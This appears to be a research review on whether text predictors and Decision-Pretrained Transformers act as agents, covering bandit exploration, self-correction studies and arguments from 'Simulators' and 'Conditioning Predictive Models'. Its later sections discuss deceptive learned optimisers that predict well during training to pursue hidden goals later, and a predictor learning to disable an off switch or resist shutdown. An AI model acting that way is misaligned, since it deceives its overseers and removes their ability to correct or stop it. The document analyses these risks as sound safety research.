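Few texts meet several of these conditions at once. When someone records their trial and error without knowing the answer, they choose each step based on what the record already shows, so the record is compliant. But each target is the next thing that person tried rather than the right answer. A model that predicts such records well would imitate a learner, much as in algorithm distillation. Corrections are more like DPT labels, since someone better informed supplies the right answer after a wrong one.

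Corrections seem to be rare in some of the data that developers use to fine-tune language models. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in public datasets. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two datasets that reasoning models generated, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. The count is rough because "however" has many other uses, and it doesn't cover the much larger body of text used in pretraining.

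A less obvious drawback of worked solutions is that their writers often know the answer before they start. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how having the answer affects a language model's reasoning. On 100 difficult maths problems, a model used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" an average of 182.5 times per answer. With the correct solution in its prompt, it used them 8.8 times, and its answers were about a seventh as long.

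They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of either kind. Training on answers written without help lowered its score on AIME24, a competition maths test, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. Kim and colleagues explain that the model learned a confident style that depends on information it doesn't have at test time. Some of the drop may also come from learning to write shorter answers, which leave less room for calculation.

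A newer training method resembles counterfactual teaching. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a student model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt supplies the target probabilities for each next word. The extra information affects the targets but never enters the student's text. Kim and colleagues tried a method of this kind on maths, using the full solution as the extra information. The trained model expressed less uncertainty, and its AIME24 score fell by about 40%. The same approach had improved results in chemistry, where the test problems were more like those in training.

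The comparison with counterfactual teaching is inferred from the set-up, but it suggests a limit to what that method can fix. A student that trains on its own text is less likely to treat its guesses as an expert's. However, a teacher who knows the answer has no need to double-check, so training on the teacher's targets still discourages checking. The same weakness keeps a DPT from pulling an arm that is useful only for the information it provides.

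### Do large models still show these failures?

Tsui tested whether a model's ability to recover from a mistake depends on who appears to have made it. The same wrong answer appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and Tsui measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in this success rate when the mistake is in the model's own reply. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of a user's mistakes but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025.

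This is consistent with self-delusion, since the models could correct the mistakes but tended to continue their own replies as if the mistakes were right. However, a user's message also ends before the model begins, which invites a fresh response, and Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate this effect from that of the role. Planted mistakes also exaggerate the practical problem, because models corrected only 4% to 11% of their own natural mistakes when they saw them in a user's message.

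Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. A predictor could be expected to respond this way, because people who write "wait" usually go on to correct something. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%, which supports the idea that it was partly caused by a lack of corrections in the training data.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) looked at longer records. Models had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns. The researchers replaced some of the earlier answers with wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the record contained more errors, even for models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free record.

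The effect is related to self-delusion and predictor-policy incoherence but doesn't directly test either. The list of numbers was fully visible, but the errors could be evidence of what sort of author produced the record, and a good predictor will predict more mistakes from a careless author. Larger models are better at detecting such evidence, so scale probably wouldn't remove the effect.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made these models aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. This fits the view that training on a model's own outputs, with feedback, repairs such failures. But they also offer a simpler explanation, since the models' earlier reasoning was not in the record and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting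 the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode turned off, process a series of records and number each answer. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history, it continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected itself. With a reminder of the true count before each message, it returned to the right number within two steps in every run. The model may only have been adding one to the last number it saw, so the result shows that it relied on its own earlier output, but not that it falsely inferred a hidden fact.

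These studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and reasoning models have since become more common. The studies also all concern how a model responds to earlier text, whereas predictor-policy incoherence concerns its future moves. Douglas and colleagues left the question of whether this incoherence affects full-size language models to future work. To test for it, researchers would need tasks in which a strong first move leads to success only if the later moves are also good, and then compare how often a model chooses that move with how well it plays afterwards.

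## How do language models behave when they must explore?

To test a language model on a bandit, researchers describe the options in words, list the choices and rewards so far, and ask for the next choice. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning. Most published tests use further-trained models, so their results don't isolate the effect of prediction. If such a model explores well, either stage could be responsible. If it explores badly, the later training may have removed an ability that the base model had.

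### GPT-4 and the five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2, all of which had further training after pretraining, on a bandit with five buttons. Each press gives a reward of 1 or 0. The best button gives a 1 60% of the time, and the others 40%. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. Some prompts hinted that the player should balance exploring and exploiting, some replaced the list of past rounds with an average for each button, and some asked the model to reason in writing before it chose. GPT-4 did best, but it was expensive to run, so most of its results come from only ten runs per prompt.

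| Player | Runs that never chose the best button in the second half | Evenness of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 |
| Upper-confidence-bound rule | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, simplest prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, simplest prompt, giving a probability for each button | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 with a hint, averages and written reasoning | 0% | 0.33 |

Evenness is five times the share of choices that went to the least-chosen button, so it is 1 if the player chose all five buttons equally often. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 failed about as often as the greedy rule.

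The version that gave probabilities is the closest to a DPT, because a program sampled each button from the probabilities GPT-4 stated. This version never got stuck, but in a longer test of 200 rounds it kept choosing all the buttons about equally often and earned much less than the standard rules. Unlike a DPT's, GPT-4's probabilities didn't concentrate on the best button as evidence accumulated, so sampling from a model's output isn't enough to produce good exploration.

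Only the last configuration in the table succeeded. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it never pressed the best button in the second half in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when the prompt listed the raw history instead of averages. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so the exploration must have come from GPT-4's written reasoning rather than random draws. A DPT, by contrast, stops exploring if the program always takes its most likely action. But GPT-4's prompt had suggested exploring, and a program had calculated the averages.

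### Greedy choices and how to fix them

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) investigated why language models explore too little. They tested Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which they describe as pre-trained. Researchers often use that word for instruction-following versions too, so the results may not reflect text prediction alone.

With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models rarely tried anything new after the first ten rounds and favoured the best button they had found so far.

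Some of this could be copying, so Schmied and colleagues also gave the models records in which one action was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy, mostly choosing the action with the best reward rather than exploring. The researchers suspect that supervised pretraining causes the copying, because models that learn by imitating recorded actions often do the same. If so, prediction hindered exploration in the small model.

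In another test, the largest model had to calculate the upper-confidence-bound rule in writing and then follow it. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when the calculation was right, it chose the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it chose the best-scoring button it had tried so far.

Reinforcement learning increased exploration. After 30,000 reward-based updates, the smallest model tried about half of the ten buttons, and an extra reward for each new button raised this to 70%. A program that made the models try every button once produced the largest improvement. With that help, the 27-billion-parameter model almost matched the upper-confidence-bound rule without further training, so it could use information it would not have gathered by itself.

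Supervised training also worked. Schmied and colleagues trained a model to imitate 32,000 runs of the upper-confidence-bound rule, and its regret was comparable to the rule's. *EVOLvE* (2024) reports that a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, outperformed the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro after training on the choices of an ideal explorer. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes earlier results in which reinforcement learning helped less than imitation on bandits like those in training. A prediction objective can therefore teach a language model to explore if the training data contains good exploration, as in algorithm distillation, whereas the DPT learned to explore without such examples.

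### More recent models

Results on later models are mixed. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models could pick the best option from past data in small tasks but did worse as the tasks grew. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better than other models of the same size from the same developer.

Too much exploration is also common. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found it in most of the "base" models it tested on two-armed bandits. "Base" here apparently means models that answer without extended reasoning, not models trained only to predict text. With only two arms, a player has soon tried both, which may be why the problem differs from Gemma2's.

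Changing the temperature did not systematically change how those models explored. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) builds posterior sampling out of separate calls to a language model. In that system, however, raising the temperature of the call that draws a sample strongly affected exploration. Randomness may help more when it affects which hypothesis the system acts on than when it affects only the wording of a final answer.

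The most detailed evidence on models from 2026 comes from Karim and Keon's *Explore or Confirm?* (2026). They simulated a laboratory that can make 60 measurements to find a good protein variant among 160,000 candidates. Each candidate is a string of four letters, and only 7% of candidates work at all. Readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. In each of 15 rounds, the model orders four measurements, of new candidates or ones it has already measured. At the end it names one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value.

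Five models did this without tools, and their only memory was the record of past orders and readings in each prompt. The table shows how often each model re-tested an old candidate and the value of its final choice. One of the two landscapes is generated by a formula, and the other uses measurements of a real protein, GB1, with the letters scrambled so that a model cannot rely on having memorized the data. The best possible value in both is 8.76.

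| Player | Re-tests, generated | Final value, generated | Re-tests, GB1 | Final value, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The scripted rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries variants that differ from it by one letter. Karim and Keon chose that number after seeing which worked best, so the comparison favours the rule. The differences on GB1 are still large, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 trying an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates, respectively, in 60 measurements.

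The three models that re-tested most used between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests even when every reading was exact. Re-testing can provide information when readings are noisy, but here a second reading could reveal nothing. The models re-tested because they were short of ideas for what to test next. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three, and on real protein data it greatly improved the final choices of two. A summary of past readings changed the re-testing rate by at most five percentage points.

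Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It found good candidates about as well as the scripted rule did, but often chose its winner after a single lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to a sensible balance, but its small lead over the rule on GB1 may be due to chance. The models might have done better with tools. Scrambling the letters also removed an advantage that models often have in practice. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, where the options were described in ordinary language, models were far better than a conventional method at picking out a few promising candidates.

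### Which goals do they choose?

In all these tests, the experimenter sets the goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the player chooses it. The player picks one of six potions to brew, then guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. After 144 free choices, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each of which played 50 times.

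| Player | Success during free choice | Success in the test | Chose the same potion again | Variety of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

Variety is the entropy of a player's choices, which is 0 if the player always chooses the same potion and 1.79 if it chooses all six equally often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one recipe and repeated it. A player who knows one recipe out of six gets 17% on the test, the median score for both models. Written reasoning raised GPT-5's test score only to 32%, and the model still chose the same potion 98% of the time.

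Molinaro and colleagues describe this as exploiting known solutions for positive feedback. It is also a reasonable strategy for a player who wants to succeed in every round and doesn't expect a test. The result is therefore better evidence that these models behaved differently from people than that they lacked ability. Most people went on to learn other recipes without any reward for it. Unlike these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the same potion without finding the recipe. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate during free choice rose from 7% to 45%.

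Centaur is the most relevant of the five to prediction, because its developers fine-tuned it on psychology experiments to predict what people do. It chose a wide variety of goals but learned few recipes. The variety depended on random sampling. At a temperature of zero, Centaur chose the same potion again 99% of the time, and its variety score fell from 1.41 to 0.01, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 1.51 to 1.30. Much of Centaur's apparent exploration, like the DPT's, therefore comes from the way a program turns predictions into actions, but Centaur, unlike the DPT, made little use of what it found.

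### A language model in a maze

Research on language models has no close counterpart to the DPT's search for a hidden goal in Dark Room. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided such a search because they had found that language models, including the most advanced, performed poorly in partly visible grids, for example by needlessly retracing their steps. They instead showed the whole grid to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, and asked it to move to a marked goal one step at a time.

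The model chose a best move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. It made no mistakes on fully open grids, but was right only 67% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in all 100 runs.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, associations from training text were competing with the goal in the prompt.

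They also trained a small network to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. It correctly identified up to 76% of squares, and its estimates of the model's position and the goal were on average less than two squares off. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% would have been right on the decoded grid. This could mean that the model was pursuing the goal using an inaccurate internal map. But a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87% versus 83%).

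The model's activity also contained some information about later moves. Before the model reasoned, a decoder could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. After it reasoned, the next move was easier to decode and the map was harder to decode. The researchers could not show that the model used the decoded map. When they replaced its internal activity with activity from an altered grid, its moves changed only if they replaced the activity in every layer at once.

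### Base models

Researchers usually experiment on models trained to follow instructions, and rarely on base models. For example, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* uses the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The best evidence about prediction alone is from *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, in which Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

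In the main task, the model chooses left or right to reach one of two states and then chooses left or right again to earn points. The first choice never earns points, so the model has to connect it with the later reward. A program drew each action from the model's probabilities. Over 100 runs of 30 episodes, Llama earned significantly more than chance and often found the best route. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

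This is good evidence that a text predictor can learn from rewards in its context. It is weaker evidence of exploration, because the prompt encouraged exploring and the first seven episodes used random actions. There are only four routes, so if each random choice was equally likely to pick any of them, the best route would already be in the record in about 87% of runs. In those runs, Llama only had to identify a good route it had already seen.

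Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's choices with several simple learning rules. Q-learning, which takes later rewards into account, fitted the choices best. A rule that repeats the most frequent past action fitted worse than chance, so Llama was not just copying past actions, as the smallest Gemma2 model did.

Q-learning corrects its value estimates with reward-prediction errors, also called temporal-difference errors. Suppose going left has an estimated value of 6, gives no immediate reward, and leads to a state where the best action has an estimated value of 9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error is about 2.9, so the estimate for going left should rise.

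The researchers looked for such errors inside Llama by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few features. One feature in layer 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the errors of their Q-learning rule, and it rose and fell at the right times when the rewards or routes changed unexpectedly. Switching off this feature made Llama earn less reward and behave less like a Q-learner, while switching off the feature with the weakest correlation did not reduce its resemblance to a Q-learner. The intervention is more convincing than the correlation, which accounts for only about a third of the variation and is the highest among many thousands of features.

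Another experiment shows why a text predictor might develop such a feature. Llama read records of Q-learning agents navigating a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted the same moves better when the records showed the true rewards than when they showed random ones. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agents were still exploring, but made later predictions worse. Switching off four features that closely followed the agents' prediction errors also reduced accuracy. Keeping track of what a learner has found out helps predict what it will do next, and ordinary text contains many accounts of people learning from results.

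Temporal-difference errors also appeared in a task without rewards. Llama read a list of words generated by a random walk on a network of 15 points in three clusters and predicted the next word. Its accuracy was 24.3%, close to the 25% maximum possible when each point has four neighbours. Some of its features correlated at 0.60 with the errors of a rule that learns which points are likely to come up later. Switching off one of these features reduced accuracy to 18.9%. Temporal-difference errors are useful for predicting many things besides reward, so finding them in a model does not show that it pursues reward.

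*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar signals during reasoning. The researchers estimated how much each paragraph of an answer changed the model's chance of reaching the correct solution, and found a small group of neurons that encode these changes. Developers often train models on this kind of problem with reinforcement learning, so the result is less informative about text prediction than the experiments on Llama.

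In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave four further-trained models bandits whose options came in fixed pairs, then tested them on new pairings. The models learned from the rewards but tended to judge an option by whether it had given a larger reward than its partner. For example, a strongly biased model would prefer an option worth 20 whose partner was worth 15 to an option worth 30 whose partner was worth 35. Hayes and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that the last layer of a base model encodes relative values, so instruction training may not be the source of the bias. However, their main bandits revealed the rewards of both options after every choice, so the models had no need to explore.

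Neither study of base models shows whether text prediction alone produces exploration. A direct test would give a base model an empty record of a five-armed bandit, sample every pull from the model's own probabilities, and compare its exploration with that of the instruction-trained version. A base model continues a text as its author might, so how well it explores could depend on whether the record looks like the work of an expert or a careless gambler. The test would need several kinds of record to measure that effect.

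## What follows for arguments about agency in pretrained models?

Many arguments about whether text predictors are agents, or could become agents, are based on the form of the training loss. A DPT's loss has the same form, and researchers know exactly what its training data contains and what an ideal model would learn from it. They can use a DPT to check whether the general premises of these arguments are true, though not to find out what a language model has learned.

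### A loss without reward

The DPT's loss contains no reward, yet the model settles on high-reward arms, and false rewards in its context mislead it. This refutes the general claim that a network will pursue reward only if its training rewarded it. The simplest argument that text predictors shouldn't pursue reward relies on that claim, because their loss contains no reward either.

The narrower premise that something in training must connect the network's outputs with reward still holds. In DPT training, the rule for choosing labels does this, and the opposite rule would produce a model that seeks low reward. Text isn't labelled by such a rule, but it contains many accounts of people trying to get things. A model can predict these better if it tracks what has worked, as Llama 3 70B did with the points in its prompt. The lack of a reward term therefore doesn't settle whether a text predictor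 acts as if it sought reward. That depends on its training text and its prompt.

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), janus argues that a predictor can outperform whoever it learned from, and offers the Decision Transformer as an example because it gets excellent results after learning from random behaviour. Lee and colleagues point out that the Decision Transformer is provably far from optimal in some common situations, and that it has little reason to behave sensibly when a user asks for a higher return than any in its data. The DPT is a better example in one respect, since it outperformed the algorithm that had chosen the pulls in its contexts. But it can't outperform its labeller, which always names the best action.

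### Whom does a DPT simulate?

In *Simulators*, janus compares a text predictor to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a person with plans, but the laws themselves have no plans. Similarly, a language model can continue a story about two characters with opposite aims and have either one lose. On this view, the network is a simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

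The DPT's training data contains two possible characters, the labeller and the random procedure that filled the contexts. The trained model tries several arms and then settles on one, which neither character does.

A defender of the simulator view could answer that the DPT simulates a different labeller in each round. With an empty record, the program's random draw might make it act like a labeller who knows that the second arm is best, and in the next round like one who knows that the fifth is. Switching between labellers in this way produces exploration, even though no single labeller explores. *Simulators* allows for this, because each generated word changes the prompt and can replace one simulated agent with another that never appeared in the training data.

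The simulator view is therefore compatible with the DPT, but it is less useful for prediction than it might seem. Someone who had studied both characters in the data would expect exploration only if they also considered what happens when a program samples the model's answers and feeds the results back in. janus argues that models trained by supervised learning can be used for only one step, because nobody can build new questions from their answers. The DPT is an exception, because each answer becomes part of the next question once the bandit pays out.

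janus also gives several reasons why a text predictor isn't well described as maximising a utility function. People's recorded actions are rarely optimal, different passages involve conflicting goals, and many words, such as the year in a date, aren't anyone's attempt to achieve something. A predictor also becomes more random when it is uncertain, which a utility maximiser isn't supposed to do. Only this last reason applies to the DPT, whose labels are always optimal actions for the same goal. But its randomness helps it explore, so random outputs may show that a model isn't a utility maximiser without showing that it will be bad at getting reward.

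### Can one predictor have any goal?

*Simulators* proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. The relabelling argument supports a version of this for separately trained models, since the same loss can produce a DPT that seeks high reward or one that seeks low reward. The full thesis is stronger because it requires that a single model can do both.

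An experimenter could test this by labelling half of the training records with the best arm and half with the worst. If each context began with a marker for the kind of label, an ideal model would learn both goals, and the user could choose between them.

Without the marker, the ideal model would assign a 50% probability to each of the best and worst arms once the record showed which they were. Sampling from these predictions would earn 0.5 per pull on average, the same as pulling arms at random. The model would have the information needed to pursue either goal but would not consistently pursue either. *On the functional self of LLMs* makes a similar point about base models, which have learned to simulate everyone in their training data and have no reason to identify with any of them.

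Text usually gives more clues, because the person who wrote the earlier words normally also writes the next ones. Suppose the pulls in each bandit context came from a player with the same goal that was used to choose the label. A model that happened to choose a few good arms would then infer that it was continuing the record of someone who sought high reward, and it would keep choosing good arms. This is a form of self-delusion, but here it would give the model a consistent goal, though chance would determine which one.

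### The case for treating language models as predictors

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask what a very capable language model might be doing internally. They narrow the possibilities to five:

- an agent that minimises its prediction loss
- an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run, even if some individual predictions get worse
- a deceptive agent that predicts well only so that it can gain power later
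- a general inductor, which considers every process that might have produced its data
- a predictive model of the world with a fixed idea of how people collected its data

Their comparison uses the idea of a camera, meaning any process that turns facts about the world into data. A language model's camera includes the writing of web pages and the programs that collect and filter them. In DPT training, the hidden facts are the arms' true averages and the camera is the labelling program. An ideal DPT closely fits their description of a predictive model, because it infers the hidden facts from the record and then predicts what the camera will show.

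The DPT behaves in a goal-directed way once a program carries out its predictions. Whether a model is a predictor or an agent is therefore a reasonable question about the network's internal workings, but a poor one about the behaviour of the whole system. Hubinger and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect a predictor to output drastic actions if it is predicting an agent that would take them. But the DPT takes actions that the labeller it predicts would never take. Hubinger and colleagues' main safety proposal is to choose carefully whom a model predicts, and the DPT shows that this choice doesn't fully determine the system's behaviour. In a bandit the difference is harmless, and it disappears once the model has enough evidence to identify the best arm.

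The same problem affects a test that Hubinger and colleagues propose. If a model trained with human feedback shows more signs of agency than people do, they would count this as some evidence that it isn't just predicting a person. But a DPT explores more than its labeller even though it only predicts its labeller. Their list of signs doesn't include exploration. It includes resisting shutdown, seeking resources and giving up something now for a later benefit. Uncertainty and random sampling are less likely to produce these by accident, so the test is more convincing for them than it would be for exploration.

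### What could turn a predictor into an agent?

Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned about reinforcement learning after pretraining. This training might produce an agent that aims for reward, or it might only narrow what the model predicts, for example to the words of a very helpful assistant. They call the second, more reassuring possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) and consider it plausible but uncertain.

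They describe two ways it could fail. A text predictor has to model people who plan, so it needs some machinery for planning. Further training could discard the rest of the simulated person but keep that machinery and use it to choose the model's own outputs. Alternatively, an exact description of the desired assistant could be so complicated that training would more easily find a network that has a simple goal of its own and works out what its trainers want.

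A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the pretrained probability of an answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose an answer starts at a probability of 1% and its reward is 5 points higher than every other answer's. Its probability rises to about 3% with $\beta=5$, to 60% with $\beta=1$, and to 100% without a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues think the result would favour their hypothesis if it held in practice.

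The Decision Importance Transformer reaches a policy of the same form by weighting recorded actions, without using reinforcement learning to train its policy network. So the same ideal behaviour can come from prediction or from reward, and we can't tell which kind of model we have from the name of the training method. We also can't tell from the policy's formula how the network computes its answers.

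Hubinger and colleagues similarly regard supervised training as a safe continuation of pretraining if the data represents the world, but they expect much the same result as from reinforcement learning if someone has selected the data for high reward. DPT labels are an extreme case of such selection because the labeller always picks an action with the highest reward. Hubinger and colleagues can therefore accept all of the DPT's behaviour and still maintain that ordinary pretraining produces predictors.

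### Does prediction give a reason to steer?

When a language model predicts a word during pretraining, that word is already in the text. The prediction can't change the word or affect which passage the model reads next. Nothing in training therefore rewards predictions for influencing the world. janus uses this argument against the idea that a language model is an agent that wants to predict text well. Such an agent should try to make text more predictable, improve itself and avoid being switched off, but janus sees nothing in the training that would encourage this.

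DPT training satisfies the premise exactly, because the contexts and labels exist before the model predicts anything. But the conclusion could mean that a predictor won't act to make its own predictions more accurate, or that it won't act to bring anything about. The DPT is a counterexample to the second, broader reading. In Dark Room, it crosses the grid to reach the reward, because the labelled moves lead there. If some tasks had an off switch that ended the episode early, and disabling it led to more reward, the labels would include disabling it and the DPT would learn to do so.

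This also limits a claim in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond D, 2024). The claim is that agents made by training a model to predict what other agents do, and then carrying out its predictions, can perform well but aren't utility maximisers and won't resist certain kinds of shutdown. The DPT supports the point about utility, since it can favour an arm that is probably the best over one with a higher expected reward. Whether it would resist shutdown depends on what the labeller would do, so a model trained on players who always stop when a referee tells them to would probably stop too.

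The narrower conclusion, that a predictor won't act to improve its own accuracy, fits the DPT better. Russo and Van Roy's extra arm, which identifies the winner but is never the label, offers a way to test this. With 11 ordinary arms, an ideal DPT gives the extra arm no probability, whereas a model that minimised its total loss over two predictions would give it about half:

| Model | Loss on first prediction | Expected loss on second | Total |
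|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal DPT | 2.40 | 2.09 | 4.49 |
| Half the probability on the extra arm | 3.09 | 1.05 | 4.14 |

The second model accepts a worse prediction now in exchange for a good chance of an easy one later. DPT training never rewards this trade, because the next record is the same whatever the model predicts. The lack of an incentive to steer also explains why an ideal DPT doesn't look for information. If a trained DPT often pulled the extra arm, that would be surprising and worth investigating, although it might have learned to do so for some reason other than accuracy.

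### Training on the model's own records

The argument changes if the model's outputs affect its later training data. Researchers call a prediction problem performative if the predictions influence what the model has to predict. Traffic forecasts are an example, because drivers who hear that a road will be busy may avoid it.

*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* describes its method of mixing in records generated by the model in these terms. In one experiment, the model generated two-thirds of the records after round 50 of 130. From then on, its weights determined its predictions and also influenced which records it had to make predictions about.

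Whether this creates an incentive to steer depends on how the training updates the weights. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ generates the record $x$, and $\ell_\theta(x)$ its loss on that record. The full gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell_\theta(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

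Following the first term on the right improves the model's predictions on the records as they are, while following the second makes the model more often generate records that are easier to predict. The second term is a standard reinforcement-learning update with accuracy as the reward, so a model trained on both terms would learn to pull the extra arm in the example above.

Wang, Pan and colleagues use only the first term. Once the model has generated its records for a round, the optimiser treats them as fixed data. The model learns to handle the situations its own behaviour leads to, but training doesn't reward it for steering towards easy ones. Training on a model's own behaviour therefore doesn't in itself create an incentive to steer.

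Performative prediction can also be unstable, because each new model changes the data, which may then require another model. Wang, Pan and colleagues didn't see this in their experiments. They explain that the best prediction for any given record is the same whoever generated it, so a flexible enough network always has the same target. This holds because the model's pulls affect which records occur but can't change which arm is best. It wouldn't hold for a forecast of a bank run, which can cause the bank run it predicts. They add that this ideal predictor also has the lowest possible loss on records it generates itself. The example with the extra arm shows this isn't true in general, because another model can lower its total loss by changing the records.

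*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies algorithms that can improve their results by changing their data, such as a recommendation system that changes which users it serves. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and warns that a change in the training method can reveal it. Suppose that developers train ten DPTs, each on its own records, and keep the one with the lowest total loss. Each update still treats the records as fixed, but the choice among the ten models also depends on how each model's actions changed its records. If one model happened to favour the extra arm, it could have the lowest loss, and the developers would keep it without intending to select for steering.

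Hubinger and colleagues warn that training language models on their own outputs departs from ordinary pretraining and increases the risk of self-fulfilling prophecies. When developers use reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, they deliberately reward it for what those answers lead to. The argument from pretraining is then no longer a reason to think the model won't steer outcomes, even if it was correct about the original model.

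### Hidden goals that last

A more serious worry is that prediction might produce a learned optimiser with a lasting goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues explain that such a model could still get a low loss, because it would predict text accurately to keep training from changing its goal, then pursue that goal later.

They consider deception less likely in a predictor than in a model trained to satisfy human preferences, which are hard to specify. Once a network has a good model of the world, the goal "predict the next word" takes little extra description, so a deceptive network has less of an advantage in simplicity. Information about being in training also does little to improve a network's predictions of most text, and because each prediction is scored separately, training does not directly encourage goals about the future.

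The DPT is a very favourable case for this argument. Once a network has computed how likely each task is, it only has to add up the probabilities of the tasks that share a best arm. A deceptive network would have to produce the same answers and also contain a goal and a reason for cooperating. The comparison is less clear for text, because the camera (the process that turns the world into data) is much more complicated. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest making data collection as simple as possible.

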